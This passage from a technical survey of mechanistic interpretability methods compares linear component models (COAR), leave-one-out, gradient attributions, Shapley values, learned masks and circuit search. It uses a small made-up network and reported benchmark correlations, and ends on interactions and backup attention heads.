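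Independent sampling avoids the problem. If the experimenter ablates each filter independently with a probability of 5 per cent, the number of missing filters in the ResNet-50 varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 33. Adding the same amount to every weight then changes the estimates for larger and smaller sets differently, so the data can determine that amount. Mixing two or three fixed set sizes also works. Adding a single measurement of the intact network takes the least extra computation, but it is a weak fix. Without a penalty, the fit will pass exactly through that point, and $t$ will include the effect of any non-linearity between zero and 1,136 missing filters.

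A user can check how serious this is for an existing component model by running the undamaged network once and comparing its output with the sum of the component model's constant and all its weights. The two should be close.

### Testing on held-out ablations

For the held-out test, Shah and colleagues drew new random sets of components, $C'_1, \dots, C'_n$. Their measure of accuracy is the Pearson correlation for each example,

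$$\rho(z) = \text{corr}\Big( \big\{ f_M(z, C'_i) \big\}_{i=1}^{n},\; \big\{ g^{(z)}(\mathbf{0}_{C'_i}) \big\}_{i=1}^{n} \Big),$$

which is 1 if the estimates lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the measured outputs, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They then averaged $\rho(z)$ over examples.

Computing the correlation separately for each example makes the test harder and better. Some photographs keep a high margin under almost any ablation, and others keep a low one. If one correlation covered all the photographs, a component model could score well just by reproducing these differences. Within one photograph, it has to predict which ablations lower the margin more than others.

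The table gives the averages. A star marks the fraction used for fitting. Leave-one-out sets each component's weight from the effect of ablating that component alone. Shah and colleagues did not report leave-one-out for the language models.

| Model | Ablated in the test | COAR | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10%* | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
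| ResNet-50 | 5%* | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5%* | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.5% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 1% | 0.89 | – |
| GPT-2 | 2.5%* | 0.85 | – |
| GPT-2 | 5% | 0.83 | – |
| Phi-2 | 1% | 0.66 | – |
| Phi-2 | 2.5%* | 0.66 | – |
| Phi-2 | 5% | 0.58 | – |

These results are good for a model that ignores all interaction between components, but a correlation of 0.65 is still some way from accurate prediction. Even after the best possible rescaling, the estimates account for only about 42 per cent of the variation between ablations on the same image.

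The paper says that the correlation "decays gracefully" on larger sets and illustrates this with the ResNet-18, where it falls from 0.74 to 0.68 as the share of missing components rises, but only from 10 to 15 per cent. The ImageNet tests doubled the number of missing components, and the correlation fell more steeply, from 0.65 to 0.48 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.76 to 0.58 for the ViT. Smaller sets seem to be easier to predict. GPT-2's component models did better at 1 per cent than at the 2.5 per cent used to fit them, perhaps because there are fewer interactions when fewer components are missing.

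Other tests in the paper gave similar figures. The average was 0.65 for a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, close to 0.7 for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the ResNet-18 on its training images and on artificially corrupted images. COAR fits a separate regression for each image, so the result on corrupted images shows that it works on unusual images, but doesn't show that weights fitted on a clean photograph carry over to a noisy copy.

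In a fully connected network with one hidden layer, zeroing several neurons changes each logit by exactly the sum of the separate changes, because there is no later layer where the neurons could interact. The average correlation for this network was 0.85. It must fall short of 1 because of errors in the estimated weights and because the margin switches to a different logit when the strongest wrong class changes. So 0.85 may be near the highest correlation this procedure can reach on a ten-class margin, and the 0.74 for a ResNet-18 looks better compared with 0.85 than with 1.

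### How much of the shortfall comes from too few measurements

A correlation below 1 is not, then, a direct measure of how badly the effects of components fail to add. Part of the shortfall would disappear with more measurements. A standard approximation for unpenalised least squares gives an idea of how much. With $N$ weights and $m$ random measurements, the errors in the weights add to each prediction an error whose variance is about

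$$\frac{N}{m - N}$$

times the variance that even the best linear model would leave unexplained. This factor is 0.05 for the ResNet-18, 0.29 for the ResNet-50, 0.71 for the ViT and 1.25 for Phi-2. For Phi-2, in other words, the uncertainty in the weights would do more harm than the assumption of addition.

Shah and colleagues report that cutting the ResNet-18's measurements to a fifth lowered the correlation from 0.70 to 0.65. Given the starting value of 0.70, the approximation predicts about 0.63, which is close for such a rough calculation.

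If it also holds for the other models, unlimited measurements would raise the ResNet-50 from 0.65 to about 0.73 and Phi-2 from 0.66 to about 0.83. These estimates are probably too high if the original fits used a penalty, which would already suppress some of the error. They suggest that the gap between GPT-2's 0.85 and Phi-2's 0.66 is not good evidence that Phi-2 is much less additive. The two models also had different tasks and components, and Phi-2 had little more than half as many measurements per unknown.

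The same calculation gives a standard error for a ResNet-50 weight of about half the size of a typical weight. A component model can still predict the effect of ablating a thousand filters fairly well, because many of the errors cancel in the sum. A claim about a single filter with a middling weight is less reliable, because there are no other errors to offset the error in that weight.

All these results come from the group that devised the method, Shah and colleagues, who presented them at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. The models were modest in size even then. A year later, *ProxySPEX* studied a larger language model, but it used decision trees over attention heads rather than a linear model over weight rows. It is still unclear how well a plain linear component model would predict ablations of individual weight rows in a current language model.

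### Leave-one-out at the same cost

The comparison with leave-one-out in the table is not quite fair, because COAR had more data. For the ResNet-50, leave-one-out needs 22,721 runs of the model, one for each component and one with the model intact, while COAR used 100,000.

The experiments with fewer measurements nearly correct for this. On the ResNet-50, COAR still predicted better than leave-one-out when it used a fifth of its measurements, or 20,000 runs, which is slightly fewer than leave-one-out uses. So with a similar number of runs, ablating about a thousand random filters at a time gives better predictions for large random sets than ablating filters one at a time. On the ResNet-18, COAR still predicted better with a tenth of its measurements, but that is 5,000 runs, about twice the 2,307 that leave-one-out requires, so there is no comparison at equal numbers of runs for that model.

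When there are fewer measurements than unknowns, a common default is to take the smallest weights that fit every measurement exactly. That choice does especially badly when the two numbers are close, as they are here, with 20,000 measurements and 22,721 unknowns. An approximation like the one above gives it a correlation of roughly 0.2, well below the 0.34 of leave-one-out. Since COAR did better than leave-one-out, its solver must have regularised the fit, either with a penalty or by stopping early.

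An intuitive explanation for COAR's advantage is that leave-one-out measures each component with the rest of the network intact, where a backup can often take over. The test removes 5 per cent of the network, including many of the backups. If two components are interchangeable, leave-one-out gives them no weight, but the regression gives them some because its data include runs in which both were missing. The two methods measure different effects, and the test uses large random removals like those COAR was fitted to. Leave-one-out might do better on a test that removed only two or three components, since its scores are exact for a single ablation.

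The benefit of the regression depends on the network. On the ViT, COAR reached a correlation of 0.76 with 200,000 runs, and leave-one-out reached 0.65 with 82,945. A gradient-based approximation to leave-one-out, which needs just one forward and one backward pass per image, reached 0.54 on the ViT but only 0.17 on the ResNet-50. Someone who wants a rough picture of a vision transformer may reasonably decide that COAR's extra 0.2 of correlation is not worth 200,000 runs. On the ResNet-50, no method that used little compute came close to COAR.

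### What the correlation does not measure

The Pearson correlation is unaffected by a constant offset, as well as by scale. Suppose three ablations give margins of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 on a photograph, so the classifier gets it wrong in the third case. Estimates of 2.4, 2.1 and 1.8 have a correlation of exactly 1 with these margins, but they are all positive, so they predict that the classifier is right every time. They would be a poor guide to how many filters to remove before the classifier's answer changes.

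Least squares limits these errors at the fraction used for fitting, because it matches actual outputs and not just their order. In the paper's plots for single images, the estimated and measured margins cover much the same range. The risk is greater when the test removes a different fraction. Each of the paper's correlations compares test sets of the same size, so the undetermined constant $t$ shifts every estimate in the comparison by the same amount and leaves $\rho(z)$ unchanged. A component model could have an excellent correlation at 5, 7.5 and 10 per cent and still be wrong about the average damage at each of them. Reporting the typical error in units of the margin alongside the correlation would reveal this, as would counting how often the estimate has the right sign.

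A more serious limitation is that random test sets differ from the sets people want to ablate. A random 5 per cent of the ResNet-50's filters includes roughly 5 per cent of those in every large layer, and its effect is the sum of over a thousand mostly small contributions. People who use component models want to ablate sets chosen for a reason, such as the ten filters with the most negative weights, or everything in one layer that responds to text. Such a set may be far smaller than those used for fitting, sit in one part of the network, and consist of filters that do related jobs, which are the conditions in which effects are least likely to add up.

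The data contain little evidence about any particular combination of filters. Among 100,000 random ablations of the ResNet-50, about 250 remove a given pair of filters together, and about 12 remove a given trio. The expected number that remove a given set of five is 0.03, so almost certainly none did. The estimate for those five depends on the assumption that their separate weights can be added, and a high average correlation over random sets does not show that the assumption holds for that set.

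Choosing the sets by weight also introduces a bias. The most extreme of the 22,720 estimated weights will tend to be those with large true values and errors of the same sign. The predicted effect of removing the top ten is therefore likely to be too large, even if the component model is unbiased for sets drawn at random. The bias is worse when there are few measurements per weight.

Testing the component model on the kinds of sets it will be used to choose takes little compute compared with fitting it. After 100,000 runs to estimate the weights, a few hundred more can cover small sets, sets from a single layer, and sets picked for their extreme weights. Each test is an ordinary component counterfactual and should compare the predicted and measured margins themselves, not just their rankings.

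## How a component model differs from methods that score components

The weights of a linear component model have to add up to a prediction, while the scores of a scoring method need not. A made-up network with three components shows how much this requirement matters. Its output on some example is

$$f = -1 + 4\,(a + b - ab) + c,$$

where each letter is 1 while that component remains and 0 after its ablation. The expression $a + b - ab$ is 1 if at least one of $a$ and $b$ remains, and 0 if both are gone. The two components therefore back each other up and are worth 4 together, while $c$ adds 1 whatever happens to the others.

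The intact network outputs 4, and ablating only $a$ or only $b$ leaves the output at 4. Ablating only $c$ lowers it to 3, ablating both $a$ and $b$ lowers it to 0, and ablating all three lowers it to −1. Every score below measures the effect of keeping a component, so a positive score means the component raises the output.

### Ablating one component at a time

Leave-one-out compares the intact network with one that lacks a single component:

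$$s_i = f_M(z, \emptyset) - f_M(z, \{c_i\}).$$

Shah and colleagues write this difference with the opposite sign, as the output after the ablation minus the intact output. A useful component then gets a negative score, although their regression gives it a positive weight. Summing the scores with the printed sign would have produced negative correlations with the measured outputs, but the reported correlations are positive, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

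Activation patching is a form of leave-one-out that replaces a component's activation with its value on a second input, such as a sentence with different names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, gives the usual argument for using a second input, which is that the component only takes values it would really produce. Like ordinary leave-one-out, activation patching needs a separate run for every component.

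In the made-up network, leave-one-out gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ the scores 0, 0 and 1. Each score is exactly right for removing that component alone. But a component model that uses these scores estimates the output as $3 + c$, so it predicts 4 when both $a$ and $b$ are removed, while the true output is 0.

Causal tracing works in the opposite direction, by restoring one activation in a corrupted run. The nearest equivalent here is to ablate every component and then restore one. Restoring either $a$ or $b$ alone raises the output from −1 to 3, so the scores are now 4, 4 and 1. Components $a$ and $b$ look dominant in this experiment but worthless in the other, even though both experiments are correct.

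### Gradient approximations

Running a model once per component is expensive when there are thousands of components. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes. If $h_i(x)$ is the component's activation on the original input and $h_i(x')$ its activation on the second input, the score is

$$s_i \approx \big(h_i(x) - h_i(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}.$$

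Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component at once. Shah and colleagues used a version for weights that multiplies each component's gradient by the change the ablation would make to its parameters.

If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient of the made-up output with respect to $a$ is $4(1-b)$. This is 0 in the intact network, where $b$ is 1, so the gradient scores are again 0, 0 and 1. Gradient methods approximate leave-one-out and therefore miss backups in the same way. They also add error whenever a component's effect is not proportional to the size of the change. Arora and colleagues found that scores from the weaker gradient methods differed from the results of actual interventions mainly for MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, and matched them much better for attention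 heads.

Several refinements change the rules of the backward pass to reduce this error. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* starts from the direction in the model's last layer that raises the logit of the chosen token. It carries that direction back through the network while holding attention patterns and neuron activations at their forward-pass values. This captures a component's effects through later layers, which the older method of direct logit attribution misses because it counts only what the component adds directly to the final logit.

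The shares in such a decomposition can add up to the intact model's output, apart from approximations. (*Layer-wise Target Propagation* gives up the exact sum at one step to keep its gradients stable.) Adding up to the intact output is a much weaker requirement than predicting ablated outputs. In the made-up network, one could split the 4 that $a$ and $b$ provide into 2 and 2, or into 4 and 0. With the constant of −1 and the 1 from $c$, either split gives the correct total of 4 for the intact network, but neither gives the right output when $a$ is removed.

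### Averaging the gradient along a path

The gradient was zero for $a$ and $b$ because it was computed only at the intact network. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many points between a reference state and the actual state. If all three components rise together from 0 to 1, with shared value $t$, the gradient for $a$ is $4(1-t)$, which averages 2 over the path. The three scores are 2, 2 and 1. They sum to 5, the difference between the intact output of 4 and the fully ablated output of −1.

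Shah and colleagues tested two methods that adapt this idea to components. Neuron conductance moves the network's input from a blank reference to the real example and measures how much of the change in output flows through each component. Internal influence applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations, treating them as the input to the rest of the network. Both need a forward and a backward pass for each point on the path, usually a few dozen in all.

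Their estimates had low correlations with the measured outputs in all three image classifiers. One likely reason is that conductance adds up within a layer but not across layers. By the chain rule, if everything passes through each layer, the scores of each layer's neurons sum to the whole change in output. Using all the scores as the weights of one component model therefore counts that change once for every layer.

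### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward fairly among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat a network's components as the players and its performance as the reward. If $V(S)$ is the performance when only the components in $S$ remain, the score of component $i$ among $N$ components is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}.$$

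The numerator is what component $i$ adds to a particular set of other components. The formula averages this over all sets of the same size, then over the sizes. The result equals the average gain from adding $i$ if we add the components to the network one by one in a random order.

This is the only formula with three properties that Ghorbani and Zou require, given that the scores must divide up the total performance. A component that never changes the performance gets zero. Two components that are interchangeable in every setting get equal scores. And if the performance is a sum of two measures, such as accuracy on two sets of photographs, each component's score is the sum of its scores on the two. (Least-squares weights without a penalty share the last property, as long as the researcher uses the same ablated networks for both measures.)

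For the made-up network, $a$ adds 4 if it joins before $b$ and nothing if it joins after. Each order is equally likely, so $a$ and $b$ get 2 each and $c$ gets 1. As with the path average, the scores sum to 5. Ghorbani and Zou write that the scores sum to the performance of the full network, which assumes that a fully ablated network scores zero.

They argue that the formula accounts for interactions, and give the example of two neurons that help when both are present or both absent, but do harm when only one is present. The formula includes all these cases but averages them. If the output is 1 when the neurons match and 0 when they don't, adding one neuron gains 1 when the other is present and loses 1 when it is absent. Both neurons therefore score zero, the same as neurons that do nothing. Someone who trusted the scores might remove one of them, which would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

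The exact calculation requires measuring every subset of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders instead. They also stop measuring once the network's performance falls below a threshold, and they take further samples only for filters that might still be in the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a small face classifier with 2,976 filters, plain sampling took around 100,000 samples to score a filter. Limiting further sampling to the uncertain filters reduced this to below 10,000 for most filters.

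The resulting ranking identified filters that the image classifier Inception-v3 relied on heavily. Removing the top 10 of its 17,216 filters lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou replaced each removed filter's output with its average, which does less damage than replacing it with zero. The scores measure how filters affect accuracy over many images, so they do not show which filters mattered for any one photograph.

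### One formula for several scores

Regression weights fit into the same picture. If an experimenter keeps each component independently with probability $p$, the weight of component $i$ is the average effect of keeping it:

$$w_i(p) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big],$$

where $S$ contains each of the other components with probability $p$.

When $p$ is one half, every set of the other components is equally likely, and the weight equals the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from political science. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists Banzhaf methods for input features and training data but none for components. A linear regression on half-ablated networks would be a Banzhaf method for components.

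As $p$ approaches 1, the weight $w_i(p)$ approaches the leave-one-out score, because the other components are almost never ablated. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the effect of restoring $i$ when all the other components are ablated. The Shapley value is the average of $w_i(p)$ over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. This is because the Shapley value averages the effect of adding $i$ over random orderings of the components, and such an ordering can be generated by giving each component a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If $i$ arrives at time $t$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $t$, which is the sampling rule for $w_i(t)$.

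In the made-up network, $a$ matters only when $b$ is missing, so the weight of $a$ is $4(1-p)$. The fitted models are below. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in output that the linear model explains.

| Each component kept | Weights of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Constant | $R^2$ | Predicted loss without $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.4, 0.4, 1 | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| 50% of the time | 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 4 |

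At 90 per cent, $a$ and $b$ are ablated together in only one run in a hundred, so that case has little weight in the regression. The fitted model predicts a loss of 0.8 for it, when the true loss is 4. At 50 per cent, the predicted loss for the pair is right, but the model predicts a loss of 2 from ablating $a$ alone, when the true loss is 0. All eight of its predicted outputs are also off by exactly 1.

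Each set of weights is the best linear fit for its own mix of ablations and fits the other mix less well. The next table gives the correlation between predicted and true outputs for all three sets on both mixes.

| Weights of $a$, $b$, $c$ | 10% ablated | 50% ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (leave-one-out) | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 1 (regression at 10% ablated) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 2, 2, 1 (regression at 50% ablated; Shapley) | 0.52 | 0.83 |

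Leave-one-out is almost as good as regression when ablation is rare, but much worse when it is common. On the ImageNet classifiers, leave-one-out also fell further behind COAR as more of the network was ablated. The Shapley values do worse than leave-one-out at a 10 per cent ablation rate, even though they are computed from all eight subsets.

The same component $a$ is thus worth 0, 0.4, 2 or 4, depending on the distribution of ablations.

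Real networks can stop working after losing a small share of their components, which narrows the choice of method. Zeroing even 15 per cent of a ResNet's filters greatly reduced its accuracy, so Banzhaf values for a ResNet would mostly describe networks that can no longer classify anything. Shapley values also include many such networks, because they give equal weight to every size of set. Ghorbani and Zou count any further changes as zero once a network falls below their threshold. Stopping there cut the computation by about a factor of ten, which suggests that a network typically reached the threshold after losing roughly a tenth of its filters. If so, a Neuron Shapley score mainly reflects a filter's effect when fewer than a tenth are missing, and the ranking might not differ much from COAR's. Shah and colleagues did not include Neuron Shapley among their four baselines, so this comparison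 has yet to be made.

### Learned masks and circuits

Some methods look for a small set of components that can perform a task without the others. A learned mask gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its own activation it keeps. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's performance, while a penalty pushes them towards zero.

In the made-up network, suppose performance is the output, and the score subtracts a penalty of 0.5 for each component kept. Keeping all three components then scores 2.5, while keeping $c$ and either $a$ or $b$ scores 3, so the mask arbitrarily drops one of the two backups, $a$ or $b$. With a penalty of 2 per component, the best mask keeps only $a$ or only $b$. A mask therefore identifies a set of components that suffices at one penalty, and its values are not amounts that can be added up. Training a mask takes thousands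 of steps, and each new penalty requires a new mask.

Circuit discovery has a similar aim. A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a task. Some researchers build a circuit by scoring every component and keeping those above a threshold. Others search by intervening repeatedly, which takes more compute but can measure the combined effect of several components.

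In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) search in this way for attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. Their prompts contain different numbers of the symbols B and C, and changing these numbers shifts the model's preference between two answer words. Zeroing a good set of heads should remove this shift, and inserting the heads' average outputs from prompts with the opposite numbers should reproduce it. They shortlist heads by estimated individual effect, then add one at a time and measure the effect of the whole set at each step.

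With both tests weighted equally, a perfect set scores 2. Sets built by measuring heads jointly scored between 1.41 and 1.88 across four orderings of the symbols. Sets of the same size chosen by ranking heads by their individual patching effects scored between 1.29 and 1.87. Joint measurement raised the score by 0.13 to 0.17 in three orderings and by only 0.015 in the fourth, where a single head was enough. The comparison did not control for the work needed to find each set.

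A search that adds one component at a time to the set it removes can also miss the most damaging pair. In the made-up example, removing $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't lower the output, so the search has no reason to pick either one first. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of their search, but it assumes that a set's joint effect is not too much larger than its members' separate effects, which is false for pairs of components that back each other up.

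| Method | Typical cost | Result for $a$, $b$, $c$ | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, activation patching | One run per component | 0, 0, 1 | Nothing in general |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | 0, 0, 1 | Nothing in general |
| Integrated gradients | One forward and one backward pass per point on the path | 2, 2, 1 | The total change along the path |
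| Shapley values | Thousands of runs per component | 2, 2, 1 | The intact output minus the fully ablated output |
| Learned mask | Thousands of training steps per mask | Keeps $c$ and one of $a$, $b$ | Not meant to add up |
| Circuit search | Many runs, more for a larger pool of candidates | Keeps $c$ and one of $a$, $b$ | Not meant to add up |
| Linear component model | 50,000 to 200,000 runs for Shah and colleagues | 0.4, 0.4, 1 or 2, 2, 1 | An estimate for every set of components |

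The results for the mask and the circuit assume a small charge per component and a search for what to keep.

A researcher can easily turn additive scores into a component model by running a few dozen random ablations and fitting a constant and a single factor that multiplies all the scores. This corrects the scale of the scores but does not change their ratios, so it cannot turn scores of 0, 0, 1 into 2, 2, 1.

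### Predicting outputs or testing a ranking

Unlike the held-out test of COAR, most tests of scoring methods check only a ranking, by keeping or removing the components at the top.

The best ranking can differ between the two operations, even in a network with three components. The next table shows the made-up network's true output after each operation.

| Ranking | Only the top one kept | Only the top two kept | Top two removed |
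|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ (Shapley; regression at 50% ablated) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $a, c, b$ | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| $c, a, b$ (leave-one-out; regression at 10% ablated) | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Removing the top two components in the Shapley ranking does more damage than removing any other pair, but they are a poor pair to keep, because $b$ adds nothing once $a$ is there. The ranking $a, c, b$ is the best for choosing which components to keep, but poor for choosing which to remove. No method in the table above produces this ranking, since any fair score treats $a$ and $b$ alike.

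Li and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pythia. Compared with choosing heads by the removal test alone, their combined criterion improved the recovery score by 0.083 to 0.111 in three of the four orderings and lowered the removal score by 0.018 to 0.049. A method's success on one kind of ranking test is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on the other.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

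Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark, MIB, to replace the improvised tests that had made methods hard to compare. Its circuit section has four tasks: completing sentences about who received an object, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. Each example is paired with a fixed second input. Each method is used to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network to all of it, and the benchmark replaces the values of everything outside each circuit with values from the second input.

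The basic measure is faithfulness. If $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that suits the second input, the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$\frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the full network and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything patched. It is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full network. In the made-up network, keeping $a$ and $b$ gives $(3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$, and keeping $a$ and $c$ gives 1.

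Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes, so they derived two scores from it. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a flat line at 1, and lower is better. As *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains, CPR is suited to finding the components that make a model do well, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on the task, including what it does badly.

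In the first round of results, attribution methods and learned masks were the best at locating circuits. The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

Both scores have critics. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can give a method a worse result for scoring components accurately. A component that strongly suppresses the correct answer has a large absolute score, so it enters the circuit early, lowers faithfulness and worsens the CMD.

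Arora and colleagues point out that CPR measures the area under the faithfulness curve with circuit size on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate it. A random ranking scores about 0.25 merely because faithfulness rises from around 0 to 1 between half the network and all of it. The circuits small enough to study by hand contain less than 1 per cent of the network, so they account for less than 1 per cent of the range of sizes.

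### Matryoshka attribution

Arora and colleagues designed a method, Matryoshka attribution, to learn a good ranking of components for all circuit sizes at once. Each component has a score that starts at zero.

1. Draw a number $k$ at random, with every value from 1 to one less than the number of components equally likely.
2. Add a constant to all the scores and squash each result to a value between 0 and 1, choosing the constant so that the values sum to $k$.
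3. Run the model with each component's activation mixed with its activation on a second input, using these values as the share of its own activation that it keeps.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

A component's share can only grow as $k$ grows, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones, which is why the method is named after nesting dolls. A single training run covers every size. Sweeping through sizes with older mask methods took about 50 times as much compute.

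If training stops after one ordinary gradient step, the expected scores match a version of integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path. Further training can move the scores away from that average, for example by ranking one backup high and the other low. The final scores are not meant to add up. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, because the constant in step 2 cancels it.

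On the secret test set of the MIB benchmark, Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best entry. On the public test set, it beat every method that Arora and colleagues had re-tuned for comparison, whether the circuits consisted of components or of connections.

These circuits are excellent at producing the right answer but are very poor copies of the model. A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer several times more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against it. By definition, their CMD must then average at least 4.6, while an empty circuit would have a CMD of no more than 1.

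The method is also trained to maximise the logit difference averaged over uniformly drawn sizes, which is nearly the same average that CPR measures on new examples. This is legitimate, but it makes the method's lead less informative about how well it would work for other uses.

Arora and colleagues partly address this with compactness, which counts how often the right answer still wins and gives small circuits much more weight. Matryoshka attribution and integrated gradients were close on compactness, and the leader depended on the kind of component. Drawing small values of $k$ more often in training put Matryoshka attribution ahead but made its CPR somewhat worse. No one has tested whether Matryoshka attribution's scores predict the outputs of randomly ablated networks, and there is no reason to expect that they would from how the method works.

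### Prediction and mechanism

A researcher who studies circuits could object that predicting the effects of ablations is not the same as understanding a network. The rule "$a$ or $b$ is worth 4, and $c$ is worth 1" shows that $a$ and $b$ are backups for each other, which the weights 2, 2 and 1 do not. The rule also gives all eight outputs exactly, however often the experimenter ablates each component.

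This is a strong objection to treating a linear component model as an explanation. A rule can also cover new inputs, unlike COAR's weights for a single photograph. For example, a correct account of how a model picks out a name should apply to sentences with other names.

But a proposed rule might be wrong, and the way to check is again to predict the output after an ablation. The rule "only $c$ matters, and the rest of the output is fixed at 3" agrees with the true network on the intact output and on all three single ablations. It fails only when both $a$ and $b$ are removed. A researcher who tested only single ablations could not tell which of the two rules was right, however convincing the explanation for either one.

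Li and colleagues tested a claim about mechanism this way. They chose eight heads using only symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers, then ablated them while the model judged which of two statements was supported by more reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the heads matter beyond the prompts used to find them. It does not show how the heads weigh the reports, and Li and colleagues avoid calling them a self-sufficient circuit.

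A correct account of a mechanism must therefore predict the effects of ablations, but accurate predictions alone don't provide such an account. The test must also include ablations that remove both $a$ and $b$. Random ablations rarely do this, so a rule that omits the backup could still pass with a good average score.

### Choosing a method

If the question concerns a few named components, it is best to ablate them in every combination. Three components need only eight runs, and the answers are exact, so a fitted model can't improve on them.

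Gradient scores are a reasonable first filter when there are hundreds of thousands of candidate components and little computing time. They can miss backup components entirely, so a low score is a poor reason to dismiss a component, and the components that pass the filter still need real ablations. Integrated gradients takes somewhat more compute, but it also uses gradients computed away from the intact network.

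Shapley values suit cases where a total has to be divided among components, for example when an auditor wants to know how much each of a network's filters contributes to an accuracy gap between two groups of people. A learned mask or Matryoshka attribution is better for finding a small set of components that still performs the task, because it can leave out a redundant component that Shapley values would rank highly.

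A component model requires many more runs than methods that score components. The extra runs are worthwhile when a researcher will need the outputs for many different ablated sets and cannot list those sets in advance. If the result must also hold for new inputs, the component model can suggest which components to investigate, but the researcher still has to propose a mechanism and test it.

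## When effects do not add: interactions and non-linear component models

A linear component model predicts the effect of ablating several components by adding their weights. The prediction goes wrong when the effect of ablating one component depends on which others are missing. Suppose only two attention heads matter for some sentence, and the output is 4 with both heads, 3 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Ablating each head separately lowers the output by 1, for a total of 2, but ablating both together lowers it by 4. The difference of 2 is the interaction between the heads.

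These heads are partly redundant, since either can produce most of the output alone. Adding the separate losses gives the opposite error when parts only work together. If the output were 4 with both heads and 0 in every other case, ablating either head would lower the output by 4. The separate losses would add up to 8, twice the true loss from ablating both.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general rule. Let $L(C')$ be the loss from ablating the set $C'$, which is the intact output minus the component counterfactual. Then

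$$L(C') = \sum_{c \in C'} L(\{c\}) + \sum_{T \subseteq C',\; |T| \ge 2} I(T),$$

where $I(T)$ is the part of the loss from ablating $T$ that its smaller subsets do not account for. The rule is exact, but a set of ten components has 1,013 interaction terms, and measuring the ten components one at a time reveals none of them.

Interactions come from the non-linear steps in a network. If the later layers only scaled their inputs and added them up, replacing one activation would have the same effect whatever the rest of the network was doing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that three things limit the interaction between a component and the information flowing around it: how far the intervention moves the component, how far the change in input moves everything else, and how curved the later layers' response is.

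To see how large this interaction is, they scored attention heads both by activation patching and by the reverse, which restores a head's original value in a run on the second input. The two scores differ by exactly the interaction. On a GPT-2 small task where the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the sentences about Mary and John, where the second sentence was less similar to the first, the correlation was 0.51, and it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

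Ablating more heads can even do less damage. On the same kind of sentence, ablating the 26 heads of GPT-2 small's known circuit lowered the logit difference by roughly 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit is gone, ablating the other 118 heads therefore raises the logit difference by about 1.

Networks built to implement a known algorithm are poorly suited to studying these effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 programs that the tool Tracr had compiled into transformer weights. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on such networks and still fail on trained ones.

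### When later components make up for a loss

Researchers often encountered interactions when they ablated a component that seemed important and the model's output barely changed. In 2023, Wang and colleagues mapped the heads that GPT-2 small uses for the sentences about Mary and John. Some heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Others, the backup name movers, have a significant effect only after researchers ablate the name movers.

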